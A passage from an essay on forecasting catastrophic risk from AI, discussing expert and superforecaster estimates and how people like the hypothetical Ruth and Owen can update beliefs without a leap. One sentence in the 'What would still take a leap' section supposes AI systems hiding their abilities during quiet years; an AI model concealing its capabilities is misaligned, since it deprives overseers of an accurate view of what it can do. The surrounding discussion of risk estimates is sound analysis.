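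Agreement on the near future is more useful for making decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly. People who accept these figures can agree that governments should prepare for serious accidents without settling whether extinction is likely. In discussing forecasts of smaller losses, Harford makes the related point that people can observe such losses and might learn something from them about larger ones.

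Even Alexander's dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor over whether AI will outperform trained forecasters includes a prediction that both sides could check against results. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own test in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor don't have to concede, because the model did not outperform the superforecasters and they had in mind people who use AI themselves. But if they and Alexander agreed on a contest between AI alone and people with AI tools, the result should move both sides in the same direction. It would do less to settle whether people can control such systems, which their safety arguments depend on.

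Harford is right that estimates of doom are often more like small talk than measurement, but people who decline to give a number still have to act. If Ruth pays into her pension, she is treating the chance that she will need it as reasonably high. She only needs to know whether the danger is above or below the point at which she would act differently, and a rough range is often enough for that. She doesn't need to decide whether the danger is 0.08 or 0.12, because she would save in either case.

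### What would still take a leap

Some people could change their view of AI risk only by a leap, because they don't let evidence shift it. This is true of a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at exactly 0, and of someone who says that only an actual catastrophe would convince him. A worried person who takes each quiet year as a sign that AI systems are hiding their abilities could become calm only by changing how he interprets quiet years. Such people exist on both sides, but in the institute's project both the sceptics and the worried specialists could name results that would shift their views.

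For everyone else, whether a leap is needed depends on what they are changing. Considering the arguments doesn't require one. The median sceptic in the institute's project spent 80 hours doing so, and the group's median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. This should reassure Ruth, who was afraid that reading would convert her, although she isn't a practised forecaster and newcomers at Harvard changed their views much more. Owen can read the sceptics just as safely, since the worried specialists did so and most of them remained worried.

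People can also come to give the danger a credence too large to ignore without making a leap. Several of the institute's sceptics thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying exactly as they would to a 25% chance. Ruth, whose credence is 0.1, already takes the risk seriously in this sense and could support safety rules now without agreeing with her friend about anything else.

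Dismissing the danger takes as much evidence as accepting it. To go from 40% to about 0.1%, Owen would need four independent pieces of reassuring evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, and a sceptic would need about as many to go the other way. If Owen changed his mind this much after a year at the bank without encountering any such evidence, he would have leapt rather than updated, even if it felt to him like coming to his senses.

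People who organise their lives around the danger from AI, or stop doing so, may need to change more than their estimate of how likely it is. Ruth would have to decide how much she cares about her present work, whether she would be good at the new job and whether it would help. She could answer these questions gradually, by standards she already has. But if she or Owen wanted the new life first and then found that every old report supported it, the change of belief would be a leap, even if the change of job was sensible.
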